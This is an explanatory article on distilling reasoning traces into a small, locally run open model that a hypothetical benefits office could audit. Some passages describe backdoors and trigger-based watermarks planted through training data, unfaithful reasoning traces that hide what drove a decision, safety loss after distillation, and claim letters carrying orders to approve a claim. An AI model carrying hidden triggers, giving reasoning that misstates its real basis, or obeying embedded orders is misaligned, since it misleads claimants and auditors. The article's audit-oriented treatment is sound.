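# Distilling step-by-step reasoning into a small open model that can be run locally and audited

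## What is being built, and what an audit would have to show

Distillation trains a small machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Since 2022, researchers have used it to transfer large language models' ability to work through a problem in writing before answering. The resulting model is small enough to run on one computer with one graphics card, without sending anything over a network. An audit of such a model is an independent check of claims about it, such as where its training data came from or how often its answers are wrong, and of the evidence for each claim.

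The following example is invented, but its sizes are realistic. A public office wants a model that decides benefit claims from written rules. It takes a model with 8 billion parameters, trains it on 100,000 worked claims written by a larger model, averaging 8,000 tokens each, and runs the result on a machine with a 24 GB graphics card in its own building.

### Tokens, parameters and reasoning traces

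A language model handles text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word, so 8,000 tokens are about 6,000 words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The numbers that determine this computation are the model's parameters, also called its weights. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters fill 16 GB, so the office's card can hold the model with some room left for the text in progress. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a 175-billion-parameter model needs at least 350 GB.

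Parameters get their values in training. During pretraining, a developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to make each token that actually comes next more probable. This lowers the loss −Σⱼ log p(tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁), where tⱼ is the token at position j. Training is expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and puts the whole training of its 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at rental prices.

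The office will instead start with a base model that somebody else has already pretrained, and continue training it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour it wants. This second step is called fine-tuning, and it can use exactly the same next-token loss. The office's 100,000 examples amount to 800 million tokens, roughly one part in 7,000 of the text used to train Olmo 3. That proportion matters to an auditor because, if the office's base model has a similar history, nearly all the text that shaped the benefits model was used before the office began fine-tuning.

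The examples are reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Suppose a rule grants a benefit to people who worked fewer than 16 hours a week on average over the last five weeks, and a claimant worked 12, 20, 14, 15 and 17 hours. The model would restate the rule, add the hours to get 78, divide by five to get 15.6, compare that with 16 and conclude that the claimant qualifies. A real trace would probably also include a recheck of the sum and a search for exceptions elsewhere in the rules, which is how traces grow to thousands of tokens.

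A model can use its reasoning trace as scratch paper because each token becomes input for the next, and models that use a trace depend on it heavily. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, cut off the reasoning of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, at various lengths and forced it to answer. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, it got 19% right after 32 tokens of reasoning, 55% after 256 and over 94% with a limit of 8,192. They also warn that student models can pick up long, useless stretches of reasoning from their teachers.

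### How a teacher trains a student

The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version of the idea. They started from the observation that a classifier's wrong answers carry information. A good image model gives a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far tinier one of being a carrot. So they trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, where ordinary training uses only the correct label. To make the small probabilities count, they flattened the distribution with a "temperature" T:

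qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the model's raw score for class i, and a T above 1 raises the probabilities of unlikely classes relative to those of likely ones. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors. A small network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests that an audit of a student's training examples could miss some of what the student learned. Hinton and his co-authors removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training set. After they corrected one parameter, the student's bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to pictures of other digits.

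Text is harder to distill than digits because the output is a long sequence in which each token depends on the earlier ones. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) describes a simple solution for machine translation. Kim and Rush ran the teacher over the training sentences, kept the highest-scoring translation it found for each, and trained the student on those translations as if they were correct. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. The procedure needs only the teacher's text, so it also works when a company provides access to the teacher without its probabilities. But the text captures only a small part of the teacher's output distribution. In one language pair, the translation they kept had, on average, 1.3% of the teacher's total probability.

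Between December 2022 and May 2023, several groups replaced the translations with written reasoning. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter student on 5,337 traces from a 540-billion-parameter teacher. The student's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 8% to 22%, while the teacher scored 57% when given eight worked examples in its prompt. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) set out the method that most later work follows, in which the teacher writes traces, those that end in a wrong answer are discarded, and the student is fine-tuned on the rest. On one set of multi-step arithmetic problems, a 6.7-billion-parameter student improved from 5% to 33%.

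They also warn that this kind of filter does not ensure that the reasoning is correct. In the benefits example, a trace that leaves out the 20-hour week and averages the other four gets 14.5, which is also under 16, so it reaches the right decision by a wrong calculation. A verifier, meaning a program or model that checks whether a trace ends in a correct answer, would accept it.

Hsieh and colleagues instead trained the student to produce the answer and the explanation as two separate tasks, so that in use it could give the answer alone. A 770-million-parameter student trained this way beat the 540-billion-parameter teacher on one benchmark. The method would suit the benefits office poorly, because when the student gives only an answer, claimants and auditors have no reasoning to read.

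Traces in that period were short, and the sample in the paper by Magister and colleagues, about a man buying tennis balls, is four brief sentences. Long traces arrived with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The paper describes training a large model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers until the model wrote hundreds to thousands of tokens before answering. DeepSeek also published smaller students, which *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists at 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Distillation has since been used for more than making small models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes laboratories that merge several specialist teachers, often no bigger than the student, into one model. Distilling a large teacher into a small student is still common, and it is what the office needs.

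### Why a small local model is not automatically an auditable one

The office wants its own model for several reasons. Claims contain medical and financial details, which can stay in the building. Once the office has the machine, another thousand claims cost little more than electricity. No supplier can withdraw the model or change its terms. The version also stays fixed, so two people with the same facts have their claims handled by the same model, even if one applies in March and the other in September. Someone who rents a model has no such assurance. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of a closed model cannot know its architecture or how it was made, and that providers can downgrade the product even for paying subscribers.

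A fixed file on a local disk helps an auditor because anyone with access can run the same claim through it a thousand times, vary one detail at a time and log everything. With a small model, such tests take little compute. But the model's 8 billion parameters contain no readable record of the text that produced them, and nobody can inspect them by eye any more than they could inspect 500 billion. Testing can also miss problems. Donaghy and colleagues argue that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, and that some biases are hard or impossible to detect until somebody examines the domain where they show up.

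Companies that publish model weights vary widely in what else they choose to document. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 points of disclosure, and the average was about 41. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential publishers of downloadable models, averaged 30, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also publish weights, averaged 81. Training data was among the most opaque topics across the industry.

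### Four levels of disclosure

Loose use of the term "open source" makes this harder to see. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) criticizes developers for applying it to models when they have released only the weights, and calls for them to also release the training and test data, the code that processed the data, the training code and the documentation. It is clearer to avoid the term and distinguish four levels, which follow Donaghy and colleagues' tiers under slightly different names.

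| Level | What an outsider gets | What an outsider can check | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers through the company's interface | Behaviour, for as long as the company serves that version | GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok |
| Open weights | The parameters, and as much about data and methods as the developer cares to publish | Behaviour of a fixed file, and its internal workings | Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM |
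| Fully open | Parameters, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model from along the way) | All of that, plus what the stated data contain | Olmo, Apertus, Marin |
| Replayable training | The same, plus the means to re-run any training step and match it bit for bit | All of that, plus whether the stated data and code produced these parameters | Open-1B |

The last two rows differ in whether a reader can reproduce the model exactly. Ettinger and colleagues publish the actual tokens that went into Olmo 3, and a reader can search them. But repeating the training would produce slightly different parameters, because computers round as they add and different hardware adds in a different order. An exact comparison is therefore impossible, and a small undisclosed addition to the data could go undetected. Open-1B, a model of 1.6 billion parameters, exists largely to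 show that a developer can make training exactly repeatable. Donaghy and colleagues call such a model "fully auditable", which is a little generous because, as they acknowledge, replay does not remove a model's biases.

The parts of a distilled model can have different levels of openness. The office could make its fine-tuning fully open by publishing every trace and every line of training code, but the base model it started from might have open weights and secret pretraining data. The teacher may be closed as well, in which case an auditor can read the traces it generated but cannot find out what in its training led to them.

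### Five questions for an audit

An audit of the benefits model has to answer five largely independent questions. For example, an auditor could establish where the model came from without learning whether it decides claims well, and vice versa.

1. Where did the data, the teacher and the base model come from? The office can name both models and produce its 100,000 traces, with the claims and rules behind them. How much further back an auditor can go depends on what the developers of the two models have disclosed.

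2. Did those ingredients produce these weights? A list of ingredients is a statement, and it can be false or incomplete. The office, or a contractor working for it, might have published one set of traces and trained on another that contained 200 more.

3. What can the model do, and what does it do wrongly? An overall accuracy figure is a start, but the office also needs to know which sorts of claim go wrong and who bears the errors. The test claims have to be new to the model. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports, so a good published score may partly reflect memory.

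4. Does the written reasoning bear on the answers? The technical term is faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the answer. The office would like to send a refused claimant the trace as the reason for the refusal. But the sum about working hours could be flawless while the decision in fact turned on the claimant's postcode. Nothing in the usual training rules this out. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward for correct final answers and for the prescribed layout, with no score for the content of the reasoning in between.

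5. Is the file that runs the one that the auditor examined? A hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes, can settle whether two files are identical. Often they are not meant to be. To save memory, people commonly run a quantised copy, one that stores each parameter with fewer bits, and this copy has a different hash from the original. It may also decide some claims differently, so either the auditor tests the quantised copy itself or somebody has to show that the results carry over.

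## Choosing the teacher and the base model

Before training, the office has to choose a teacher to write the 100,000 worked claims and a base model to become the student. An auditor can read everything the teacher contributes, because the office stores it as 800 million tokens of text. The base model contributes its parameters, and its developer may never have published the text used to train them. An undisclosed training history is therefore a smaller problem in a teacher than in a base model. It still matters, because a teacher can pass traits to a student through text that never mentions them, especially when both are built on the same base model.

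### Full traces, or answers and summaries

The office can run a teacher with open weights on a machine it owns or rents, and can see every token the model generates. The strongest models are closed and run on their developers' servers. Their developers hide the reasoning and return only the answer, often with a short summary. For the claimant in the earlier example, the summary might include only that the average was 15.6 hours, below the limit of 16. It would omit the addition, the recheck and the search for exceptions, which are the most important parts for training the student.

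OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a November 2026 post on how the company stops others from copying its models, describes an internal experiment that measured how much cybersecurity skill a student loses when it trains on what a user normally sees instead of the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The researchers started each training run from the same pretrained student and used a teacher's work on programming and defensive security tasks. One student trained on the exact traces. The other trained on the user-visible material: the final responses, the reasoning summaries and the teacher's interactions with software tools. Both began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on a fixed set of examples. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), the examples included traces from a teacher at the level of Astra, OpenAI's flagship line.

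After SFT, the exact-trace student usually scored higher on the security benchmarks. Much of that advantage disappeared after both students went through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward for success. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the exact-trace student then led only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, the student trained on summaries did better. ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the same result more favourably, as an advantage that persisted with more computation. One possible explanation is that exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough computation to finish.

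OpenAI still concludes that hiding the traces can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its experiment did not involve anything like benefit claims. With those reservations, the result mildly favours a teacher with visible traces. The office plans to use SFT, the stage at which exact traces helped. But with a single graphics card and a queue of claims, it may have to keep the model's reasoning short, and the full advantage would probably not last if the office added reinforcement learning later.

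Students can also learn a good deal without seeing any of the teacher's reasoning. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on only a teacher's actions in multi-step tasks. They left the space for reasoning empty and added a penalty that kept the student's probabilities close to its original ones on text it had written. When they switched the reasoning back on, the student reasoned in its own style but acted more like the teacher. With the open model Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher, Qwen3-4B's success rate on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, rose from 7% to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. With a closed teacher, GPT-5.6 Luna, and OpenAI's summaries of its reasoning, it reached 48%.

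So a closed teacher is usable, at least for tasks like these. But the method suits the office badly, because the office wants to send claimants the student's reasoning, and here that reasoning follows patterns the student had before distillation. The office would have no full teacher traces to check and no examples of the reasoning it wants.

Even when a closed provider shows its model's reasoning, the customer cannot tell whether the provider has altered it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite a teacher's traces so that they kept their meaning and correct answers but were less useful for training a student. The rewriting cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, and stronger students lost more. A verifier that checks only final answers would accept all of these traces. Ma and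 colleagues also used rewriting to plant a watermark, which trains the student to give a set response to a chosen trigger so that the provider can test for it later; an auditor would consider this a backdoor. The paper shows that a provider could do these things, not that any provider does, but an office that runs its own teacher can at least rule out a provider rewriting the traces after the teacher generates them.

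The office may not need a very strong teacher either. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained an American base model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and its score on financial reasoning improved. A version trained on the base model's own outputs reached the same score. The Chinese teacher censored questions sensitive in China more than matched control questions, by 45 points on the study's scale, while the students stayed at the level of the untouched base model. The study comes from CTGT, a company that markets models to the finance industry, and its censorship result does not rule out the transfer of other traits. Still, it is a good reason to try a modest teacher on a sample of claims before paying for a large one.

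### Keeping the teacher and reading its probabilities

The office can store an open teacher and its hash so that an auditor can query the same model five years later. A closed teacher may have changed by then. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI began applying some of the new protections to the older GPT-6 Astra after launching GPT-6.2 in November 2026. If an auditor later wants to know why the teacher misread a rule, the version that misread it may no longer be available outside the company.

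Open weights also let the office see the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. SFT on finished traces does not need these probabilities, but on-policy distillation does, because the student writes its own attempts and the teacher scores each token. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) argues that scoring every token makes training much more efficient. The method is simplest when the teacher and student divide text into the same tokens. Closed services offer few token probabilities or none, so choosing a closed teacher would probably rule out this method.

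Readable traces may also become harder to find. Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for this later stage of training at the Chinese company ByteDance, said in December 2026 that he expects models to do more of their thinking in internal numbers and less in text, which would make the remaining traces odder and less useful for training. According to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026), he gave this as one reason why ByteDance does not distill. His other reason is that a few trillion tokens of distilled data improve a model so quickly that its developers can no longer tell how good their own pretraining was. This second problem hardly affects an office that does no pretraining, but the first is a reason to keep a copy of a good teacher whose traces are still readable.

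### Licences, terms of use and the distillation dispute

Some open-weight licences set conditions on what people do with a model's outputs. DeepSeek published R1 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allows distillation. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also allows it, but anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs must begin its name with "Llama".

The terms for closed models are stricter. OpenAI restricts, with some exceptions, using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic has similar rules, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*. A model that decides benefit claims hardly competes with ChatGPT, but the office would want a lawyer to read the current terms, and preferably written permission, before relying on that argument for a public service.

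These terms are part of a dispute between the United States and China. Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* explains that distillation is not unlawful in itself, and that the conflict is over how some companies obtain the outputs. American developers accuse Chinese competitors of using fraudulent accounts, and warn that the copies lack the originals' safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI places people associated with Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, at the core of one campaign in July 2026. Moonshot denied that month that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. China's commerce ministry said the American accusations have no basis in fact or law, and that American companies distill Chinese models themselves, according to unwire.hk's *美國 AI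 加強反蒸餾* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a press report that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Some of the accusations are about extracting reasoning that developers had hidden, which OpenAI and Anthropic say their newer safeguards have made much harder.

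Using an openly licensed teacher lets the office avoid any contract with the closed companies, but the license does not establish where the teacher's abilities came from. If the office used a Kimi model, an auditor tracing the data back would reach this same dispute and have no published training data to resolve it.

### How far back the base model lets an auditor look

Small Qwen models are popular students, and two of the experiments described so far used Qwen3-4B. Alibaba published the Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits modification and commercial use. VentureBeat reports the same licence for Olmo 3, and the developers of Apertus and Marin also use it. The office can therefore legally do much the same with any of these models, but they differ in what outsiders get along with the weights.

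Olmo 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. Ettinger and colleagues list what it has released besides the parameters:

- the tokens used in each stage of base-model training, and the larger pools of text from which Ai2 drew them, including 9 trillion tokens for pretraining
- the examples used afterwards to train the reasoning and chat versions
- the code for cleaning the data, removing duplicates, training and testing
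- intermediate checkpoints and training logs

Apertus, from Swiss public universities, and Marin, from a project led at Stanford, are fully open too. Marin's developers go further by running their experiments in public, including the failed ones. Alibaba supplies Qwen3's weights and a technical report, but not the training data.

Ettinger and colleagues also compared finished models on the same set of tests, three of which bear on the office's work to different degrees. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles in which several written constraints must all hold, and IFBench checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

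| Model | Published with the weights | AIME 2025 | ZebraLogic | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Data, code, checkpoints, logs | 78.1 | 80.1 | 68.1 |
| K2-V2 Instruct 70B | Data, code, checkpoints | 70.3 | 79.2 | 57.7 |
| Apertus Instruct 70B | Data, code, checkpoints | 0.1 | 9.0 | 26.0 |
| Marin | Data, code, checkpoints, record of experiments | not included | not included | not included |
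| Qwen 3 32B | Technical report | 70.9 | 88.3 | 37.3 |

The scores show that a fully open model can reason about as well as an open-weights model of the same size. They are less useful for choosing a base, because they were measured after all of each model's training. Apertus's score of 0.1 on AIME probably reflects a lack of training in long reasoning more than a weak base. Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, scored only 0.9 on the same exam. The office will do its own reasoning training, so it needs to compare base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter base beats every other fully open one, but they could not compare it with the base of Qwen3 32B, which Alibaba has not released. Alibaba has released the base of Qwen3 8B, so the office could use that one.

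Choosing Qwen over Olmo 3 would make it harder for the office to trace a fault to its origin in training. Suppose an auditor finds that the benefits model refuses claimants who mention epilepsy more often than others with the same hours and income. With either base, she can run the same claims through the untouched base model to see whether the tendency was there before the office began training. With Olmo 3, she can also run them through earlier checkpoints to find out roughly when it appeared, and search the text used in that period for passages about epilepsy and benefits. Ai2's OlmoTrace automates part of such a search. With Qwen, she can't trace the tendency back any further than the base model. Outsiders can't search any of the Qwen 3 training set, which Ettinger and colleagues put at about six times the size of Olmo 3's.

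Undisclosed training data also make test results harder to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments on open-weights models in which random or otherwise meaningless rewards improved scores as much as correct ones. They suggest that the base models may already have seen the test questions. An office using such a model could credit its 100,000 traces with teaching what the model had already memorised.

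A modern base model has usually learned from other teacher models already. Ai2 deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in Olmo 3's midtraining, a 100-billion-token stage after the main pretraining. That stage has 125 times as much text as the office's own training set, though only part of it consists of traces. The student will therefore start with some reasoning habits that the office did not choose, but with Olmo 3 an auditor can read the examples it learned from.

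Ai2 has since extended the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning in Olmo 3.1. In October 2026, it introduced Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Larger fully open models may follow, but the office needs a small one.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

If the office is in the European Union, the AI Act applies to it in two ways, the first of which concerns the model. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content and adopt a copyright policy, even if they give the weights away. Someone who fine-tunes such a model takes on similar duties only if the change is large. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model.

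The office is nowhere near it. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. One pass over the office's traces takes 6 × 8 billion × 800 million, or about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Pretraining a model of that size on 5.9 trillion tokens takes about 2.8 × 10²³, and a third of that is 9.4 × 10²². Even ten passes would bring the office to less than half a percent of the threshold.

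The second way concerns the use and brings heavy duties. The Act classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The office becomes the provider of such a system by building it and putting it into service under its own name. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have to manage risks, document the system and the origin of its training data, keep automatic logs, arrange human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough. As a public body, it also has to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. The Act's exemption for free and open-source software does not cover high-risk systems. It is less clear how much the office must find out about text that somebody else used in pretraining, but with a fully open base model it could at least find out what that text was.

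### The office's choice and its cost

In the example, the office starts from the base version of Olmo 3 7B. It has slightly fewer than the 8 billion parameters assumed so far, but the example keeps that figure, which somewhat overstates the memory and computation needed. Olmo 3 can handle about 65,000 tokens at once, enough for a claim, a long extract from the rules and an 8,000-token trace.

The teacher is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, so both models are fully open. They use the same tokens, so on-policy distillation remains possible. They come from separate pretraining runs but were trained on much the same text, so an auditor should still test for inherited traits. The main drawback is that Olmo is weaker than the best closed models. Qwen 3 32B also beats it on ZebraLogic, arguably the closest of the three tests to applying rules to facts. Olmo's large lead on IFBench should be treated with some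 caution because Ai2 researchers created that benchmark. A sensible office would test several candidate teachers on 500 past claims with known correct decisions and personal details removed, then switch to a stronger open-weights teacher if Olmo did clearly worse. The example assumes that Olmo did not do clearly worse.

Both downloads are free. At two bytes per parameter, the teacher takes up 64 GB, too much for the office's own card, so the office rents two H100s, the data-centre processors Ai2 used to train Olmo 3. Because these machines are in someone else's building, the claims the office sends to them must not contain real people's details. Suppose the two cards together write 2,000 tokens a second by working on dozens of claims at once. The 800 million tokens then take about 111 hours. At $2 per card per hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use, the office pays $444, or roughly $900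 if it discards half the traces. A closed teacher at $10 per million tokens, a price invented like the speed above, would cost $8,000 for the same amount of text, and closed providers generally charge for the hidden reasoning too. Either sum is probably small compared with the wages of the staff who check the traces.

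## Building and recording the set of reasoning traces

The office has to decide which claims to give the teacher, how many attempts to request for each, which attempts to keep and what to record about them. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested most of these decisions in more than 1,000 experiments. In the main series, they changed one step at a time. For each change, they built a set of 31,600 examples, trained the same 7-billion-parameter student on it and averaged its scores over eight tests in mathematics, programming and science. Differences of less than one point on this 100-point average are usually noise. None of the tests involves applying written rules to a person's circumstances, so the office should use the results mainly to decide which steps to test itself.

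### Collecting the questions

The source of the questions made a large difference to the student models' scores. Guha and colleagues tried 62 sources, using DeepSeek-R1 to write all the traces. Student models averaged 38.8 with the best programming source and 21.6 with the worst. Questions written by people did no better, as a group, than questions written by language models. Variety alone did not help either. The two best programming sources together gave 41.3, while the same number of questions spread over sixteen sources gave 36.4.

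Harder questions usually made better training data. When the researchers had a small model rate the difficulty of the programming questions and kept the hardest, the average score rose from 39.7 (with random selection) to 43.0. For mathematics, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer every question and kept the questions with the longest answers, which raised the average from 35.2 to 41.9. When they used GPT-4o-mini instead, the average fell to 6.8, so even a filter that sounds sensible needs to be tested on a small set first.

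The office can't send real claims to rented machines, so in the example it writes a program that invents claimants. The program draws hours, income and dates, works out the correct decision from the rules, and passes the facts to a language model that turns them into a letter. The office still needs to train a model because the program can only decide claims when the figures are in labelled fields, and real claimants write letters. The program also can't handle rules that call for judgement, such as whether someone had a good reason for applying late, so experienced staff have to write and decide those cases by hand.

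Inventing the claims also avoids a licensing problem. Guha and colleagues list more than a dozen chemistry textbooks marked "all rights reserved" among the sources for their questions.

Training on the set can also change behaviour that its questions don't cover. Guha and colleagues' student model fully complied with 14.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test before training, and with 55.5% after training on 1.2 million traces about mathematics, programming and science. If the office wants its model to ignore letters containing orders to approve a claim, it should include such letters in the set.

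### Removing overlap with the tests

To keep test questions out of the training set, Guha and colleagues discarded a question if it shared any run of 13 tokens with a test question, or if the two were at least 75% similar by this measure:

similarity = 100 × LCS(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. In a check on 3,092 copied test questions, some with synonyms or altered formatting, and 3,000 clean ones, the method missed 12 of the copies and threw out 1.4% of the clean questions.

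The office can't use this method unchanged. Every claim comes with an extract from the same rules, so a 13-token match would flag the whole set. Two letters that differ only in one week's hours would also count as near-copies, even if one claimant qualifies and the other doesn't. The office should compare only the facts of each claim. Before it generates anything, it should also set aside some combinations of circumstances for testing.

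### Drawing several traces for each question

The software picks each token partly at random, so a teacher will answer the same question differently each time. Guha and colleagues compared one, four and sixteen traces per question, keeping the size of the set fixed so that more traces per question meant fewer questions. With exact duplicates removed, the science averages were 35.0, 35.8 and 36.2. The mathematics averages were 41.7, 39.2 and 40.1, although the paper's main text lists four traces as the best choice for mathematics. The differences are small enough that a developer short of questions can safely reuse them, which is why the researchers chose sixteen.

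The office draws four traces per claim so that it can choose among them, not to get more data, since it has a program that can invent any number of claims.

### What a verifier catches and misses

Removing wrong answers mostly didn't improve the student in these experiments. For mathematics, filtering with a GPT model as verifier gave a score of 40.0, while discarding the same number of traces at random gave 41.6. With an earlier version of the data, a 7-billion-parameter student did worse after verification (41.9 against 45.0), but a 32-billion-parameter student did better (64.5 against 62.1). One possible reason for the lack of consistent improvement is that verification removes hard questions, which the teacher gets wrong more often, and a failed attempt at a hard problem may still demonstrate useful methods.

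Guha and colleagues also ran a legal experiment much closer to the office's work, classifying US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. DeepSeek-R1 wrote five traces for each of 2,000 opinions. A student trained on the traces that matched the experts' labels got 82.8% right, compared with 73.9% for R1 and 27.1% for the student before training. Training on the traces that agreed with the majority of R1's answers instead gave 81.9%. This is encouraging for an office that wants a small specialist, but no student was trained on unfiltered traces, so the experiment doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

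More importantly, all these tests score only the final answer, so they can't show whether verification improves the reasoning, which the office plans to send to claimants.

A verifier that checks only the decision also accepts traces with faulty reasoning, which the student may then learn. Suppose the reasoning in a trace is that the claimant who averaged 15.6 hours qualifies because three of the five weeks are under the limit of 16. The decision is right, but a student that learns to count weeks will also approve someone who worked 15, 15, 15, 20 and 20 hours, an average of 17.

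A decision with two possible outcomes is also easy to guess. If the teacher is lost and effectively tosses a coin, the chance that at least one of four traces reaches the right decision is

1 − (1/2)⁴ ≈ 94%

so keeping any trace with the right decision would let in nearly all of these claims. If the office instead requires three correct decisions out of four, a coin-tossing teacher passes 31% of the time, while a teacher that decides such claims correctly nine times out of ten still passes 95% of the time. The stricter rule will remove some hard claims that the student could have learned from, and staff can write traces for the most important of those.

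The office can also check some of the steps by telling the teacher to end each trace with the rule it applied and every figure it calculated. The verifier then compares these with the program's values. The trace based on counting weeks has no average, so it fails. This check won't catch an error in the program, or a trace that includes 15.6 but bases its decision on something else. Staff should therefore read a random sample of the accepted traces. If they read 300 and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted traces have a fault a reader would notice.

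Verifiers can also fail because of how an answer is formatted. Guha and colleagues scored one student model on 500 mathematics problems with two programs that extract the final answer from the text. Its measured accuracy was 55.0% with one program and 82.2% with the other.

### Selecting traces and removing duplicates

The office could generate more good traces than it needs and keep the most instructive. Li, Emad and colleagues (2025), in *NaturalThoughts*, tested several ways of selecting them, using DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. One method kept questions on which R1 and a model without long reasoning disagreed, as a sign of difficulty. Another favoured traces that used several distinct strategies, such as checking a result or backtracking, and a third favoured long traces. These are the averages of the student's scores on the paper's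 four tests:

| Selection method | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 500,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.4 | 50.3 | 53.5 |
| Models disagree | 47.6 | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Varied strategies | 47.3 | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Long traces favoured | 47.5 | 51.4 | 54.4 |

At the office's number of 100,000 examples, careful selection added 0.9 to 1.6 points, while going from 10,000 random examples to 100,000 added almost 4 points. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, the best method beat random selection by only 0.6 points at 100,000 examples. Selecting by disagreement did worse than random selection at 500,000. The office can reasonably skip elaborate selection, at least until it has a first student to improve on.

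Removing duplicates had no consistent effect in experiments by Guha and colleagues. With one trace per question, removing exact copies helped in mathematics and made almost no difference in science. Removing near-copies as well gave the lowest average score in both subjects. Near-copies are some of the office's most useful claims, because an average of 15.6 hours and one of 16.4 lead to opposite decisions. Guha and colleagues also tested distilled models on several versions of a simple puzzle that all needed the same reasoning. One 32-billion-parameter model solved two versions almost every time and another version almost never. The office should therefore remove only exact copies.

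### The fit between teacher and student

A teacher model's test scores poorly predict how well students learn from its traces. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, did about as well as DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics competitions, but students trained on its traces averaged 49.0 on the mathematics tests, compared with 64.8 for those trained on R1's. The best teacher Guha and colleagues found was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, although it averaged slightly less than R1 across twelve tests and scored 22 points less on an Indian engineering entrance exam. Students trained on its mathematics traces averaged 71.6.

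The experiments don't isolate the reasons for this, but two are plausible. SFT makes every token the teacher wrote more probable, whether or not the student could have worked it out. A strong teacher may go from five weekly figures directly to the average because it can do the sum without writing it down. A small student learns to skip the same step and may get the wrong number. Very long traces cause a different problem, because the student has to keep track of thousands of tokens and reach an answer before it reaches its token limit.

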